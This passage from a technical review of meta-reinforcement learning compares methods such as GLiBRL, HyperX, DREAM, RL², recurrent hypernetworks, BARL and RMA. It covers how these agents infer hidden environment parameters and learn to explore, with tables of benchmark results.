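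The other tests came from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Its ML10 and ML45 sets have 10 and 45 training tasks, respectively, and each set also has five new tasks for testing. In the December 2025 version of the paper, GLiBRL's success rate was up to 2.7 times variBAD's. In the revised version, GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate of all the methods on both sets.

You and Kurniawati also ranked seven methods on each test task at many points during training and averaged the ranks, where lower is better. The table shows four of the methods. One of them, MAML, learns starting weights for a policy that a few gradient steps can adapt, and keeps no belief.

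| Method | Mean rank on ML10 | Mean rank on ML45 |
|---|---|---|
| GLiBRL | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| MAML | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| RL² | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| variBAD | 3.94 | 3.83 |

MAML therefore did slightly better than GLiBRL on ML10 by this measure. With only five test tasks, one or two can decide which method ranks higher. GLiBRL ranked better than MAML at closing a door and opening a drawer, but much worse at sweeping an object into a hole (4.43 against 2.14). They tied at placing an object on a shelf, where all seven methods performed almost equally. The lead on ML45 is just as narrow.

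GLiBRL's headline figures come from two versions of the method. The simpler version treats the noise in each state variable as independent, while the fuller one learns how the noise in different variables is related. The simpler version had the higher success rate on ML10 and the fuller one on ML45, and the main results use the better version for each benchmark. If You and Kurniawati chose between them by test performance, the comparison with other methods somewhat favors theirs. Both versions predicted next states much more accurately than a version that assumed a fixed amount of noise.

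These results are good evidence that GLiBRL works in practice, but they do not isolate the effect of exact inference. VariBAD could have ranked low because of collapse, the amortisation gap, or something unrelated to its belief. RL², which has no ELBO or explicit belief, ranked above variBAD on both sets.

### What the policy loses without the covariances

GLiBRL computes a full belief over the weights but passes only their means to the policy, leaving out the covariances, which describe how uncertain the agent is. Training became highly unstable when You and Kurniawati included the covariances, and they leave the problem to future work.

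In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the best action can depend on how uncertain the agent is, as well as on its mean estimate. In the one-weight example, the robot starts with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.50. If its first two pushes both produce a change of 1.0, the mean stays at 1.00 but the standard deviation falls to 0.14. A robot that has not pushed yet may do well to push, while one that has already pushed twice may do better to swing. A policy that receives only the mean and the current state has to treat the two cases alike.

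GLiBRL's policy is slightly less limited. All its means start at zero, and each weight's mean stays there until the agent meets a situation in which that weight's feature matters, so the pattern of means gives some indication of what the agent has experienced. But GLiBRL rescales the means to almost the same overall length before passing them to the policy. This accounted for most of the improvement over passing on the raw means. The policy can still easily recognise the start of an episode, when every mean is zero, but the rescaling removes much of the difference between a little evidence and a lot.

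The policy can still learn to explore because it trains on the return from whole episodes, unlike the 2013 agent, which planned as if its mean estimate were true. If trying both directions first raises the average return, the policy can learn to do that whenever the means are near zero. It learns the best response to a summary of the belief, which is Bayes-optimal only when the summary contains everything relevant to the decision. GLiBRL's inference is closer to exact Bayesian updating than variBAD's, but variBAD's policy is closer to the definition of a Bayes-adaptive policy because it also receives the standard deviations.

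The running tasks are unlikely to expose this weakness, because the agent can learn the right direction from the reward within a few steps, after which little uncertainty remains. A long search for a hidden goal would be a better test, since the agent would have to keep choosing where to look next from the places it had not yet ruled out.

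## How does the agent find the experience that reveals the parameters?

An encoder can infer a hidden parameter only from experience that depends on that parameter, such as a bat's response to a push. During meta-training, the policy decides which experience the encoder receives, but the policy also depends on the encoder. The encoder learns to recognise heavy bats from trajectories in which the robot pushed one. The policy won't learn to push unless pushing leads to more reward. That requires an encoder that can interpret the response and a policy that can already swing a heavy bat well, and the robot has neither at the start of training.

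*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. The paper's example is a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Finding the ingredients helps only if the robot can cook with them, but it can't practise cooking until it has found them.

A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have this problem, because it already knows how it would use whatever it finds out. In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a racing agent on a track of unknown slipperiness should drive and brake a few times first, even though this slows its first episode. The difficulty is in training such an agent.

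### How training can settle on standing still

Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, used sparse rewards to make a harder version of variBAD's test, in which a two-legged robot isn't told which direction to run. Within 5 units of its starting point, the robot receives only a small penalty for effort. Further out, its speed is also added to its reward if it is running the right way and subtracted if it is running the wrong way.

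The best plan is to run one way until the robot can tell from the reward whether the direction is right, and turn around if it isn't. But partway through training, the robot may have learned to run and not yet to turn around. Running then gains reward in half of the environments and loses as much in the other half, so it averages zero before the penalty for effort and less than zero after it. Standing still avoids most of that penalty, so training favors it, and the robot then never collects the rewards that would teach it to turn around.

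VariBAD, RL² and PEARL all had final returns of about zero. Better inference would not have helped, because a policy given the exact belief, which is easy to compute here, also failed. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) identifies conditions much like recurring structure and memory as essential for exploration to emerge from reward alone. The recurrent agents had both in this test, so those conditions are not sufficient.

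Rewards don't have to be rare for this to happen. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, tested agents in dark rooms containing hidden objects, each worth between −4 and 2 points. A new object is worth −1 point on average. One in three has a positive value, averaging 1 point, which the agent can collect again in each later episode. Exploring raises the agent's total score only if it returns to good objects more than three times. Early in training it doesn't do so reliably, so it learns to avoid objects altogether. Over ten episodes, RL² and variBAD scored 0.2 and hardly moved. When Norman and Clune made every object worth between 0 and 2, both agents moved around and did reasonably well.

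### HyperX

Zintgraf and colleagues' solution, HyperX, keeps variBAD's encoder, decoder and policy, and adds two bonuses to the reward during meta-training.

One bonus is for new hyper-states. A network g, with random weights that never change, turns each hyper-state into a list of numbers. A second network, f, learns to reproduce those numbers for the hyper-states the agent has visited. The bonus is the remaining error:

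novelty bonus = ‖f(s, b) − g(s, b)‖²

The error is small for hyper-states the agent has visited often and large for unfamiliar ones. Since the belief b is part of the input, a familiar position counts as unfamiliar when the belief changes. If the robot runs left and discovers that left is wrong, it gets a high bonus for positions on the right, because it has rarely been there with that belief.

Early in training, however, the encoder's beliefs are meaningless, so it means little that one of them is new. The other bonus is therefore for experience that the model can't yet explain:

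error bonus = −(average over z ~ b of [log p(r | s, a, s′, z) + log p(s′ | s, a, z)])

The decoder's error measures how badly it predicts the latest reward and state from the current belief. The encoder has already received both, so a good belief would contain what the decoder needs. A large error suggests that the encoder needs more data from that part of the environment.

Each round of meta-training then has four steps:

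1. The agent acts in a batch of environments and updates its belief after every step.
2. HyperX computes both bonuses, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them to the reward.
3. The encoder and decoder train on the ELBO, the policy trains on the reward with bonuses, and f trains on the visited hyper-states.
4. The weights on the bonuses shrink.

The bonuses fade out, so the policy ends its training on the real reward, with no incentive to keep exploring for its own sake. The agent receives no bonuses in a new environment.

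### How well the bonuses work

The table shows returns in the sparse running test. The last three agents received the exact belief.

| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| variBAD | −1.1 |
| HyperX, error bonus only | −0.7 |
| HyperX, novelty bonus only | 462 |
| HyperX, both bonuses | 819.6 |
| Exact belief, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new positions | 639 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new hyper-states | 824 |

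HyperX did almost as well as an agent with the exact belief and a novelty bonus. The agent with a bonus for new positions often discovered that it was going the wrong way, returned to the area without rewards and stayed there, because it got no bonus for passing through familiar positions with its new belief. However, Zintgraf and colleagues helped HyperX by picking out the part of the state that mattered, since they computed its novelty bonus from only the belief and the robot's horizontal position.

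In another test, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle of tall grass around a mountain. The agent can walk round the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb the mountain, see the treasure and go straight to it. Climbing has a slightly higher penalty per step but is better overall. HyperX learned to climb in all 10 training runs, while variBAD always walked round the circle. HyperX learned to climb in 7 of 10 runs with only the error bonus, and in none with only the novelty bonus.

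A third test had three goals worth 1, 10 and 100 points per step, and the agent had to reach them in order. VariBAD stayed at the first goal. With a bonus for new positions, it reached the second. Only HyperX reached the third, which was in a room the agent had already explored. HyperX also found hidden goals more often than variBAD in a sparse-reward test with a four-legged robot.

These are tests in which ordinary training fails. On two robot-arm problems, reaching and pushing, variBAD already succeeded every time, even with sparse rewards, so HyperX could not improve on it. *MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a rival method, found that HyperX could also do worse. In a row of four rooms with a hidden goal in each, HyperX scored 14 against variBAD's 88. With a two-jointed arm searching for one hidden goal, it scored 506 against variBAD's 474, but only one of the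 three published HyperX settings tested worked at all. The paper's own agent, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, scored 137 and 656 on the same two problems.

HyperX also did poorly in Norman and Clune's dark rooms, scoring −0.2. Its bonuses lead the agent to gather experience it would otherwise miss, but the real reward still penalises exploration until the agent can use what it finds.

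Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, instead change how the encoder is trained. An encoder learns little from reconstructing rewards when rewards are sparse, so they also train it to recognise which environments are alike. Their method outperformed existing ones on sparse-reward robot tasks.

### DREAM: learning what is worth finding out

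Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, avoids the circular dependence by training the policy that uses the information before the agent can find that information itself. DREAM requires a label for each training environment, such as "kitchen 12", but not the true hidden parameters.

One network turns the label into a latent embedding z, and an exploitation policy learns to act on z. The two train together to maximise

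expected return − λ × I(z; label),

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much z reveals about the label. The penalty removes everything from z that doesn't help to earn reward. For the robot cook, z should keep the location of the ingredients and drop the color of the walls.

A separate exploration policy then learns to recover z without the label. An encoder guesses z from the trajectory so far, and each step earns

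exploration reward = (error of the guess before the step)² − (error after it)² − c,

where c is a small charge that discourages wasted steps. The exploration policy earns this reward even if the exploitation policy is still poor. In a new environment, which has no useful label, the agent explores for one episode, and the encoder's guess takes the place of z afterwards.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a problem in which only one exploratory action reveals the label. RL² estimates the value of that action from the reward that follows, which is low until the agent has learned to use the label, so it rarely tries the action again. With eight actions and 10% of choices made at random, it would try the action about once in 80 episodes. DREAM only has to learn that the action makes the label predictable. Liu and colleagues prove that, in problems like this, the amount of training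 data DREAM saves grows exponentially with episode length.

Another test of DREAM used a grid with four colored buses, whose destinations differ between environments. During its exploration episode, DREAM rode the useful buses and ignored grey ones that led nowhere helpful. Without the information penalty, it wasted time on the grey buses. When the grid contained a map of the bus routes, DREAM learned to go to the map. VariBAD and a variant of RL² did no better than an agent that never explored. As in the rooms example, even perfect posterior sampling would never consult the map.

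In a cooking problem, DREAM was nearly optimal and the RL² variant earned 3.8 times less reward, although only 1 of the 64 possible kitchens was new at test time. In a 3D world observed through camera images, only DREAM learned to walk around a barrier and read a sign showing which object to collect.

Liu and colleagues designed these tests to require exploration that differs from ordinary behavior, and their scores exclude rewards and penalties from the exploration episode. DREAM also needs enough reward to train the exploitation policy, and Zintgraf and colleagues point out that it could fail if rewards are so rare that this policy never starts to learn.

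### A short probe within a single episode

A patient may have only one episode, so Yang and colleagues identify the hidden parameters from just its first few steps. In their method, single-episode policy transfer, a separate probe policy acts for 2 steps in the navigation task with reversed controls, 5 on the acrobot and 8 with simulated HIV patients. An encoder turns this short trajectory into an embedding, which a control policy uses for the rest of the episode. Neither policy trains further in the new environment.

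The probe policy's reward is the ELBO of the trajectory it produces. This favors trajectories that the encoder and decoder can reconstruct well, but these don't necessarily reveal the hidden parameter. A bat at rest, for example, is predictable but uninformative. Yang and colleagues argue that any randomness in the environment rules out such useless probes, but randomness unrelated to the hidden parameter would not obviously do so. DREAM's reward measures progress towards identifying the parameter more directly. Still, the ELBO worked better than its opposite, a reward for hard-to-reconstruct trajectories, in both the navigation task and the HIV simulation.

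| Agent | Steps to reach the goal, navigation | Steps to swing up, acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Told the true parameters | 12 | 88 |
| Single-episode policy transfer | 20 | 100 |
| Killian and colleagues' network | 34 | 169 |
| One policy for all environments | 49 | 114 |

The averages count a failed navigation episode as 50 steps, so the single policy's average implies that it almost never reached the goal. Inferring the parameters from the control policy's first steps, instead of from a probe, made navigation much slower but hardly affected the acrobot, probably because an ordinary swing already reveals enough about its masses. A policy trained on the hardest acrobot environments, with no inference, needed only 91 steps.

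The probe also saves computing time. A navigation episode took 0.04 seconds with the probe, compared with about 43 minutes for Killian and colleagues' network, which had to retrain during the episode.

### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

A bonus can get an agent to explore and still leave it with the wrong behavior. A well-known failure is the "noisy TV": an agent that earns a bonus for surprising observations may sit watching a screen that flips channels at random. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, analyse such bonuses by splitting the value of a hyper-state into two parts:

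value of (s, b) = value of (s, prior) + [value of (s, b) − value of (s, prior)]

The part in brackets is the value of the information the agent has gathered. It is zero for the noisy TV, because knowing which channels appeared doesn't help the agent earn more reward.

They then prove which bonuses are safe. Choose any function φ of the agent's history, such as the number of places it has visited, and at each step pay

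bonus = γ × φ(history now) − φ(history one step ago).

Added up over n steps with discounting, the intermediate terms cancel:

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + … = γⁿφₙ − φ₀

If φ is bounded, the term γⁿφₙ approaches zero as n grows. Every policy then receives the same total bonus, −φ₀, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. Lidayan and colleagues show that only bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged in every Bayes-adaptive MDP. HyperX's bonuses don't have this form, so it matters that they fade out.

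They tested the result with two slot machines that pay out 10% and 90% of the time, in random order, and a limit of 10 plays. With φ set to the number of plays on whichever machine paid first, the agent learned faster than without a bonus and still reached the optimal strategy. When they gave the agent that number directly as a bonus, it never reached the optimal strategy, because the bonus made it more rewarding to stay with the bad machine if that machine happened to pay first.

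The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that training will find it. In a separate test, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A safe bonus based on the car's current distance from the bottom didn't speed up learning, but one based on the greatest distance it had reached so far did.

Lidayan and colleagues also give a case where not exploring is correct. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that provides reliable food, and a nearby bush has a 10% chance of being better. If later rewards count for little, the caterpillar should stay on the weed. So an agent that never explores may be stuck in training or Bayes-optimal, and its behavior alone doesn't show which.

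### What a separate probing phase costs

The bat example shows what the robot loses by using a fixed probing phase. As before, the robot starts with a 30% belief that the bat is heavy, and a push gives the expected response 80% of the time. The right swing earns 10 points, the wrong swing earns 2, and a careful swing earns 8. Suppose that each push deducts 0.4 points and the robot can push at most twice.

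| Rule | Average score for the swing | After paying for pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Never push | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Always push once | 8.76 | 8.36 |
| Always push twice | 9.04 | 8.24 |
| Push again only if the first response is slow | 8.98 | 8.42 |

Always pushing twice identifies the bat best and produces the best swing, but earns less reward overall than pushing once. A fast response leaves the robot 90% sure that the bat is light, so a second push isn't worthwhile, while a slow response leaves it undecided. A fixed probing phase can't adapt to the response. Yang and colleagues tried a version that chose at each step between probing and control. This more flexible policy is better in theory, but it was harder to train and did worse than the fixed probe except when the dynamics changed during the episode.

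Norman and Clune's results are similar. Their method, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploration policy learns from episodes that help the exploitation policy do better than before, regardless of the reward earned while exploring. After training, Norman and Clune test how many exploration episodes give the highest total reward, and the agent explores for that many episodes in every new environment.

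In the dark rooms, First-Explore scored 2.0, compared with 0.2 for RL² and variBAD. In a maze where most of the possible goals carried a penalty, variBAD, which trains one policy on total reward, learned to spin on the spot and scored exactly 0. First-Explore scored 0.47 there. The best possible agent would score at most 0.64, so First-Explore gave up at most about a quarter of the achievable reward by using a separate phase.

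That comparison measures only reward. First-Explore's exploration policy ignores penalties, so Norman and Clune warned that a robot cook trained this way might endanger people or damage the kitchen while trying a recipe. They suggested adding a separate penalty for unsafe actions during exploration but did not test it.

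## Can a memory network do the same without an explicit belief?

VariBAD and GLiBRL both infer a belief and then pass it to a policy. A simpler method is to give the policy a memory, train it on reward alone across many environments, and let training determine what the memory holds. RL², the recurrent baseline in several of the earlier experiments, works this way.

### One network trained on return

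*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described the method. The policy is a recurrent network. At every step it receives the current state, its previous action and the reward that followed, then updates its memory and chooses the next action. In *RL²*, the network also receives a signal that marks the end of each episode, because the agent keeps its memory across episodes and resets it only when a new environment begins.

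An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes in an environment. Training therefore favors a slow first episode if it leads to several much better ones. This method uses no encoder loss, decoder or prior. The weights stay fixed after training, so any adaptation has to happen in the network's memory. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, its choices between slot machines were no better than chance.

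Training on return can teach a network to give up immediate reward for information. In another of their tests, the agent had five plays on 11 slot machines. Nine of the first ten machines paid 1 and the other paid 5, and the good machine could change each time. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount showed which machine paid 5 (0.2 meant the second machine, for example). Playing the eleventh machine first earns 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others earns 1.4. But it allows four plays on the best machine, for a total of about 20.6, while trying the ten machines one by one would earn 11 on average. The trained agent played the eleventh machine once and then the best machine every time, which is like reading the map in the rooms example. Posterior sampling, even with the correct prior, searched the first ten machines instead.

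Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed methods and gave the Bayesian ones the true prior. The table shows total rewards. The random MDPs had 10 states and five actions, with 10 steps per episode.

| Problem | Posterior sampling | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 slot machines, 10 plays | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 slot machines, 100 plays | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 slot machines, 500 plays | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
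| Random MDPs, 10 episodes | 138.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random MDPs, 100 episodes | 1,939.5 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² did well on short problems but fell behind on long ones. The best competing method in the second and third rows is the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for a player who plays forever and discounts later winnings. RL² can beat it when the number of plays is fixed, because that is a slightly different problem. But with 50 machines and 500 plays, RL² earned about 5% less. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it then performed as well as the index. This showed that the network was capable of the better strategy but had not learned it through reinforcement learning.

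Other results suggest that training is the weak point. In mazes seen through a camera, the agent took an average of 52 steps to reach a target in the first episode and 39 in the second, but it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs. Wang and colleagues trained an agent to learn, from a single try, which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward. With the best settings and the better of two network designs, 43% of training runs reached the highest possible performance.

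Unlike the exact update from the 2013 hidden-parameter model, a learned memory can also handle a hidden parameter that changes during an episode, provided it changed during training too. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the odds of two slot machines changed rarely in some episodes and often in others. The agent gave more weight to recent rewards when the odds changed often.

### Why the memory should come to hold a belief

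*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network with no explicit belief should behave as if it had one. The argument starts with prediction. Each round of training draws a hidden parameter θ from the prior and generates experience from the environment that θ defines. The network never receives θ, and its loss depends only on the experience.

Suppose a network has to predict how a bat will respond to a second push. Of the 380 simulated bats that moved slowly in the BAMCP example, 240 were heavy and 140 light. On the second push, 192 of these heavy bats and 28 of the light ones move slowly again. A network that has seen one slow movement therefore does best to predict another with a probability of 220 ÷ 380, or 58%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, but the network only has to match frequencies in its training data. In general, the prediction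 with the lowest average loss is

sum over θ of b(θ) × P(next observation | θ),

where b is the belief after everything observed so far.

A recurrent network has only its memory and the latest observation to work from, so it can predict well at every step only if its memory retains everything in the past that affects later predictions. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and the belief is one of several. For the bat, the number of slow movements minus the number of fast ones is enough, since a slow and a fast movement cancel out. A network could store that number without ever representing a probability.

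To predict the next toss of a coin with unknown bias, you only need to count the heads and tails so far. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The points formed nearly the same grid that the two counts would produce, with "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" leading to almost the same point.

Choosing actions is harder than predicting, because the optimal actions are unknown and the agent's own policy affects what it observes. The network can be trained to imitate an expert that knows each environment, but Ortega and colleagues show that this produces posterior sampling instead of a Bayes-optimal policy. In the rooms example, such an expert doesn't need the map, so a network that imitates the expert never learns to read the map. Imitating the Gittins method worked for Duan and colleagues because that method isn't given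 the odds and has to explore. Without an expert that explores, the network has to train on return to learn to explore.

An agent trained to maximize return can keep less than the full belief. Two slow pushes leave the robot 87% sure that its bat is heavy, and three leave it 96% sure. The heavy-bat swing is best in both cases, so a robot that is about to swing can forget the difference without losing any reward.

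The argument assumes that the network is large enough to represent the optimal strategy and that training finds it, which didn't happen with 50 slot machines. It also doesn't guarantee that the network will act optimally on histories unlike those in training, such as much longer ones.

### Trained networks against exact Bayesian agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this argument on 14 problems with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction problems, such as guessing the next toss of a biased coin, and four were choices between two slot machines. All lasted 20 steps. They trained ten recurrent networks on each problem. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact Bayesian agents. Networks that behaved differently early in training behaved much the same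 by the end.

Similar behavior doesn't prove that the memory contains anything like a belief, so they also compared the agents' internal states. They gave both agents the same experience and trained a third network to translate one agent's state into the other's. They then replaced an agent's state with the translated one and checked whether its outputs stayed the same.

Translating from the network's memory to the Bayesian agent's state worked very well, so the memory contained the information in the exact belief. The opposite translation was less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the memory also keeps irrelevant details. For example, the Bayesian agent is in the same state after "heads, tails, heads" as after "tails, heads, heads", but the network's memory may differ because training doesn't penalise it for remembering the order.

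In the slot-machine problems, however, even the states of untrained networks translated fairly well. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to give every history its own pattern of activity, so another network can compute the belief from that pattern. Being able to read a belief from a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and the similar outputs are better evidence.

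These problems are also very simple, since two to four numbers describe each belief and the agent's actions never change the state of the environment. The results confirm that ordinary training can reach Bayes-optimal behavior, but not that it does so for a robot with dozens of unknown physical parameters.

A successful network also has the weaknesses of a Bayes-optimal agent. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such an agent maximizes only the average return and, in an unfamiliar situation, acts as if its estimate of its own uncertainty were correct. For example, a robot trained on bats would treat a sledgehammer as some kind of bat. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that made agents respond to risk and to their own lack of knowledge in simple decision problems.

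### Recurrent hypernetworks

If training on return is enough, RL² should do about as well as methods with an explicit belief, but many papers found that it did worse. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022) found recurrent agents competitive. Beck, Xiong and colleagues considered that evidence inconclusive in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023). The 2022 comparison included only one method designed for meta-training, and the recurrent agents still did clearly worse on two of four difficult problems despite extra tuning.

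Beck and colleagues changed how the memory affects the policy. In their version of RL², a recurrent network summarises the history, and a policy with fixed weights takes this summary as input. In a recurrent hypernetwork, the summary instead goes to a network that outputs all the weights of a small policy, which chooses an action based on the current state. At the start of training, the hypernetwork produces the same policy for every history, and training gradually makes the policies differ. Without this starting point, the method performed much worse.

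They compared it with variBAD, which also had a hypernetwork, and with several methods that learn to infer a description of the environment supplied during training. They tried five learning rates for every method, with three training runs for each. The settings they did not tune favored the existing methods. Within each test, all the agents in the table trained on the same amount of experience.

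| Test | What the agent has to infer or remember | Recurrent hypernetwork compared with the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of a 5 × 5 grid | Place of the goal | Higher return and faster learning |
| Two-legged robot | Direction to run | Much higher return |
| Four-legged robot | Direction to run | Much higher return |
| Two-legged robot | Target speed | Slightly higher return |
| Walking robot | 65 physical parameters | Slightly lower return |
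| Minecraft, 16 rooms | A signal shown before the first room | Higher return (variBAD was the only rival) |

One grid, designed to be hard for the recurrent hypernetwork, showed the goal only at the first step of each episode, and the agent had to learn to remember it from the eventual reward alone. The hypernetwork still learned faster than the methods that trained directly on the goal's location.

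Only the walking robot task tests hidden dynamics. The method with the highest final return on that task had trained on the true values of the 65 parameters, but its lead was small, and it was among the worst methods on the grids and the two-legged direction task. VariBAD had to infer the dynamics without those values, and it did not beat the recurrent hypernetwork.

On the ML10 set of robot-arm tasks, the recurrent hypernetwork succeeded 17.2% of the time and variBAD with a hypernetwork 13.9%. The results are too noisy for this difference to mean much. An earlier study found the opposite order, and when Beck and colleagues repeated its variBAD experiment three times, the final returns were 33, 3 and 19.

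Plain RL² did poorly on the simulated robots, so memory alone does not explain these results. Part of the problem was that its policy received the current state only through the memory, which had to hold both the agent's current position and everything it had learned about the environment. When the policy also received the state directly, RL² improved considerably and did about as well as the hypernetwork on two of the robot tasks. VariBAD's policy already receives the state directly, so comparing it with an RL² policy that doesn't will underestimate what a memory can do.

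Most tests used only three runs per method, so small differences are unreliable, but the large wins on the direction tasks are hard to dismiss. They also agree with GLiBRL's robot-arm experiments, in which RL² ranked above variBAD.

### Larger networks and language models

A transformer can replace the recurrent network. It keeps its recent steps in its context and reads them directly, so it doesn't have to compress them into a fixed-size memory. The full history is a sufficient statistic, and training only has to teach the network how to use it. Researchers often call this in-context reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from the experience in its context while its weights stay fixed.

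*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* traces the development from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist agent. It describes two techniques that helped the Adaptive Agent scale: distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, and an automated curriculum, which chooses the environments the agent trains on next. The survey also warns that, without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell whether the abilities that emerge in large models are genuine meta-learning.

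Language models adapt in a similar way when they try one approach to a question, notice a problem and switch to another. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the correct answer as the hidden parameter. Its method, BARL, has a model write five solutions to a training question. Each solution's answer defines a possible environment in which that answer is correct. BARL then scores every reasoning step by its weighted average value across these environments. An environment gets more weight if the model finds its answer plausible, and less if its predicted rewards differ from those the model received. BARL therefore rewards the model for abandoning an answer that the evidence has ruled out.

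In a small experiment, a network had to write a particular symbol three times in a row, with enough time to try all 27 combinations of three symbols. It was trained on 0 and 1 and tested on 2. Ordinary training taught it to write 000 and 111, which failed on the new symbol, while BARL taught it to keep trying new combinations. But BARL's list of possible environments included the one that rewards 222, which gave it information about the test that ordinary training lacked.

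The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Across four benchmarks, three models with up to 8 billion parameters averaged 60.3%, 65.1% and 59.3% with BARL, compared with 58.4%, 63.5% and 58.9% with GRPO, a common training method that rewards correct final answers. For the first two models, rewarding progress towards the correct answer, with no belief over answers, produced more than half of the improvement. BARL improved efficiency more than accuracy, using up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO in tests on the smallest model.

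BARL uses an explicit belief only in training. When the model answers a new question, it receives no rewards and has no list of candidate answers, so it has to use the text it has already written to decide when to switch approaches. The trained model is therefore also a memory network.

### When an explicit belief is worth having

An explicit belief gives the agent more to learn from. Every transition tests the decoder's predictions, while an agent trained only on return learns little until it finds reward. This helps explain why Humplik and colleagues' belief network did better than a recurrent agent without one when rewards were sparse. But the extra training signal doesn't always help. When Beck and colleagues added an inference objective to their recurrent hypernetwork on the grid, its return fell, even when the new objective had a tenth of the weight. The extra signal also doesn't reliably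 solve exploration. In the sparse running test, variBAD stood still, just as RL² did.

An explicit belief is easier to inspect than a memory network's hidden state. For example, VariBAD's decoder shows the probability the agent assigns to a reward being in each cell of a grid. Reading the same information from RL²'s memory requires training a separate network on known parameters or exact beliefs. Even then, that network's output may not show what information the policy uses.

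A belief with a decoder can also support planning. BAMCP needs environments that it can sample and simulate, which RL² does not provide. If an engineer changes the reward after training, an agent with a model of the dynamics can plan for the new goal. RL² would need retraining, and its memory may have discarded information that the new goal requires.

Discarding information spares the agent from modeling details that don't affect reward. A decoder can use much of its capacity on such details, and its errors can degrade the policy. VariBAD worked best on the walking robot when its decoder didn't predict next states.

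If an agent only needs a high return and trains in a simulator that takes little compute to run, a recurrent hypernetwork is a sensible first choice, because it is simpler than variBAD and did at least as well in Beck and colleagues' tests. The case for it is weaker when the agent has to infer physical parameters, because they tested that only with the walking robot.

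## How do robots and simulated vehicles infer physical parameters?

Roboticists can train a network to infer friction, masses or motor strengths in a simulator, where the true values are available as correct answers. Humplik and colleagues' belief network was also trained on true values. Roboticists call such values privileged information. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns against accidentally giving them to the policy that will run on the real robot, where they won't be available.

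Like domain randomisation, the methods below randomise the physics in training, but they also infer the physical parameters of the current environment. A walking robot can then adapt its gait to ice or carpet instead of walking cautiously on both.

### Predicting the parameters

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, trained two networks. One is a universal policy, which takes the state and the true parameters as inputs and learns by reinforcement learning across many random environments. The other performs online system identification, which means estimating the parameters while the robot is moving. It takes the last few states and actions, and supervised learning adjusts it to minimise

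‖predicted θ − true θ‖².

In a new environment, the policy receives the predicted parameters instead of the true ones at every step. Three steps of history were enough, the number Yu and colleagues describe as the minimum for learning dynamics that involve acceleration.

The policy learns first, using the true parameters, so its training doesn't require a good estimator. But when Yu and colleagues first combined it with the identification network, it performed much worse than it had with the true values. The network had trained only on runs in which the policy received the true parameters. Once the network made an error, the policy acted on it and produced movements unlike any in the training data, which made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues fixed this by letting the policy act on the mistaken estimates, labelling the resulting movements with the true parameters, and training the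 network again. After a few rounds, the policy did nearly as well with the network's estimates as with the true values.

In one of four simulated tasks, a robot arm had to throw a block of unknown mass to a height of 2 metres. In another, a one-legged robot hopped along a track where the friction changed partway. The robot adapted, although friction had never changed within a training episode. A policy that kept using the original friction value did worse.

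The hardest task, swinging up a pole of unknown length with an unknown weight at its tip, required the network to estimate four numbers, two of them velocities. Yu and colleagues considered identifying many parameters at once to be unsolved, and they did not test the method on a real robot.

### Recovering an encoding instead

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, had 17 unknown numbers to deal with on a four-legged robot: 12 motor strengths, three for the load and its position, one for friction and one for the height of the ground. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, doesn't try to recover all 17. It trains in two phases:

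1. An encoder compresses the 17 true values into eight numbers, z. The policy takes z, the robot's state and its previous action, and chooses target angles for the joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
2. The encoder and the policy stay fixed. A second network, the adaptation module, takes the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second, and learns to output the same z.

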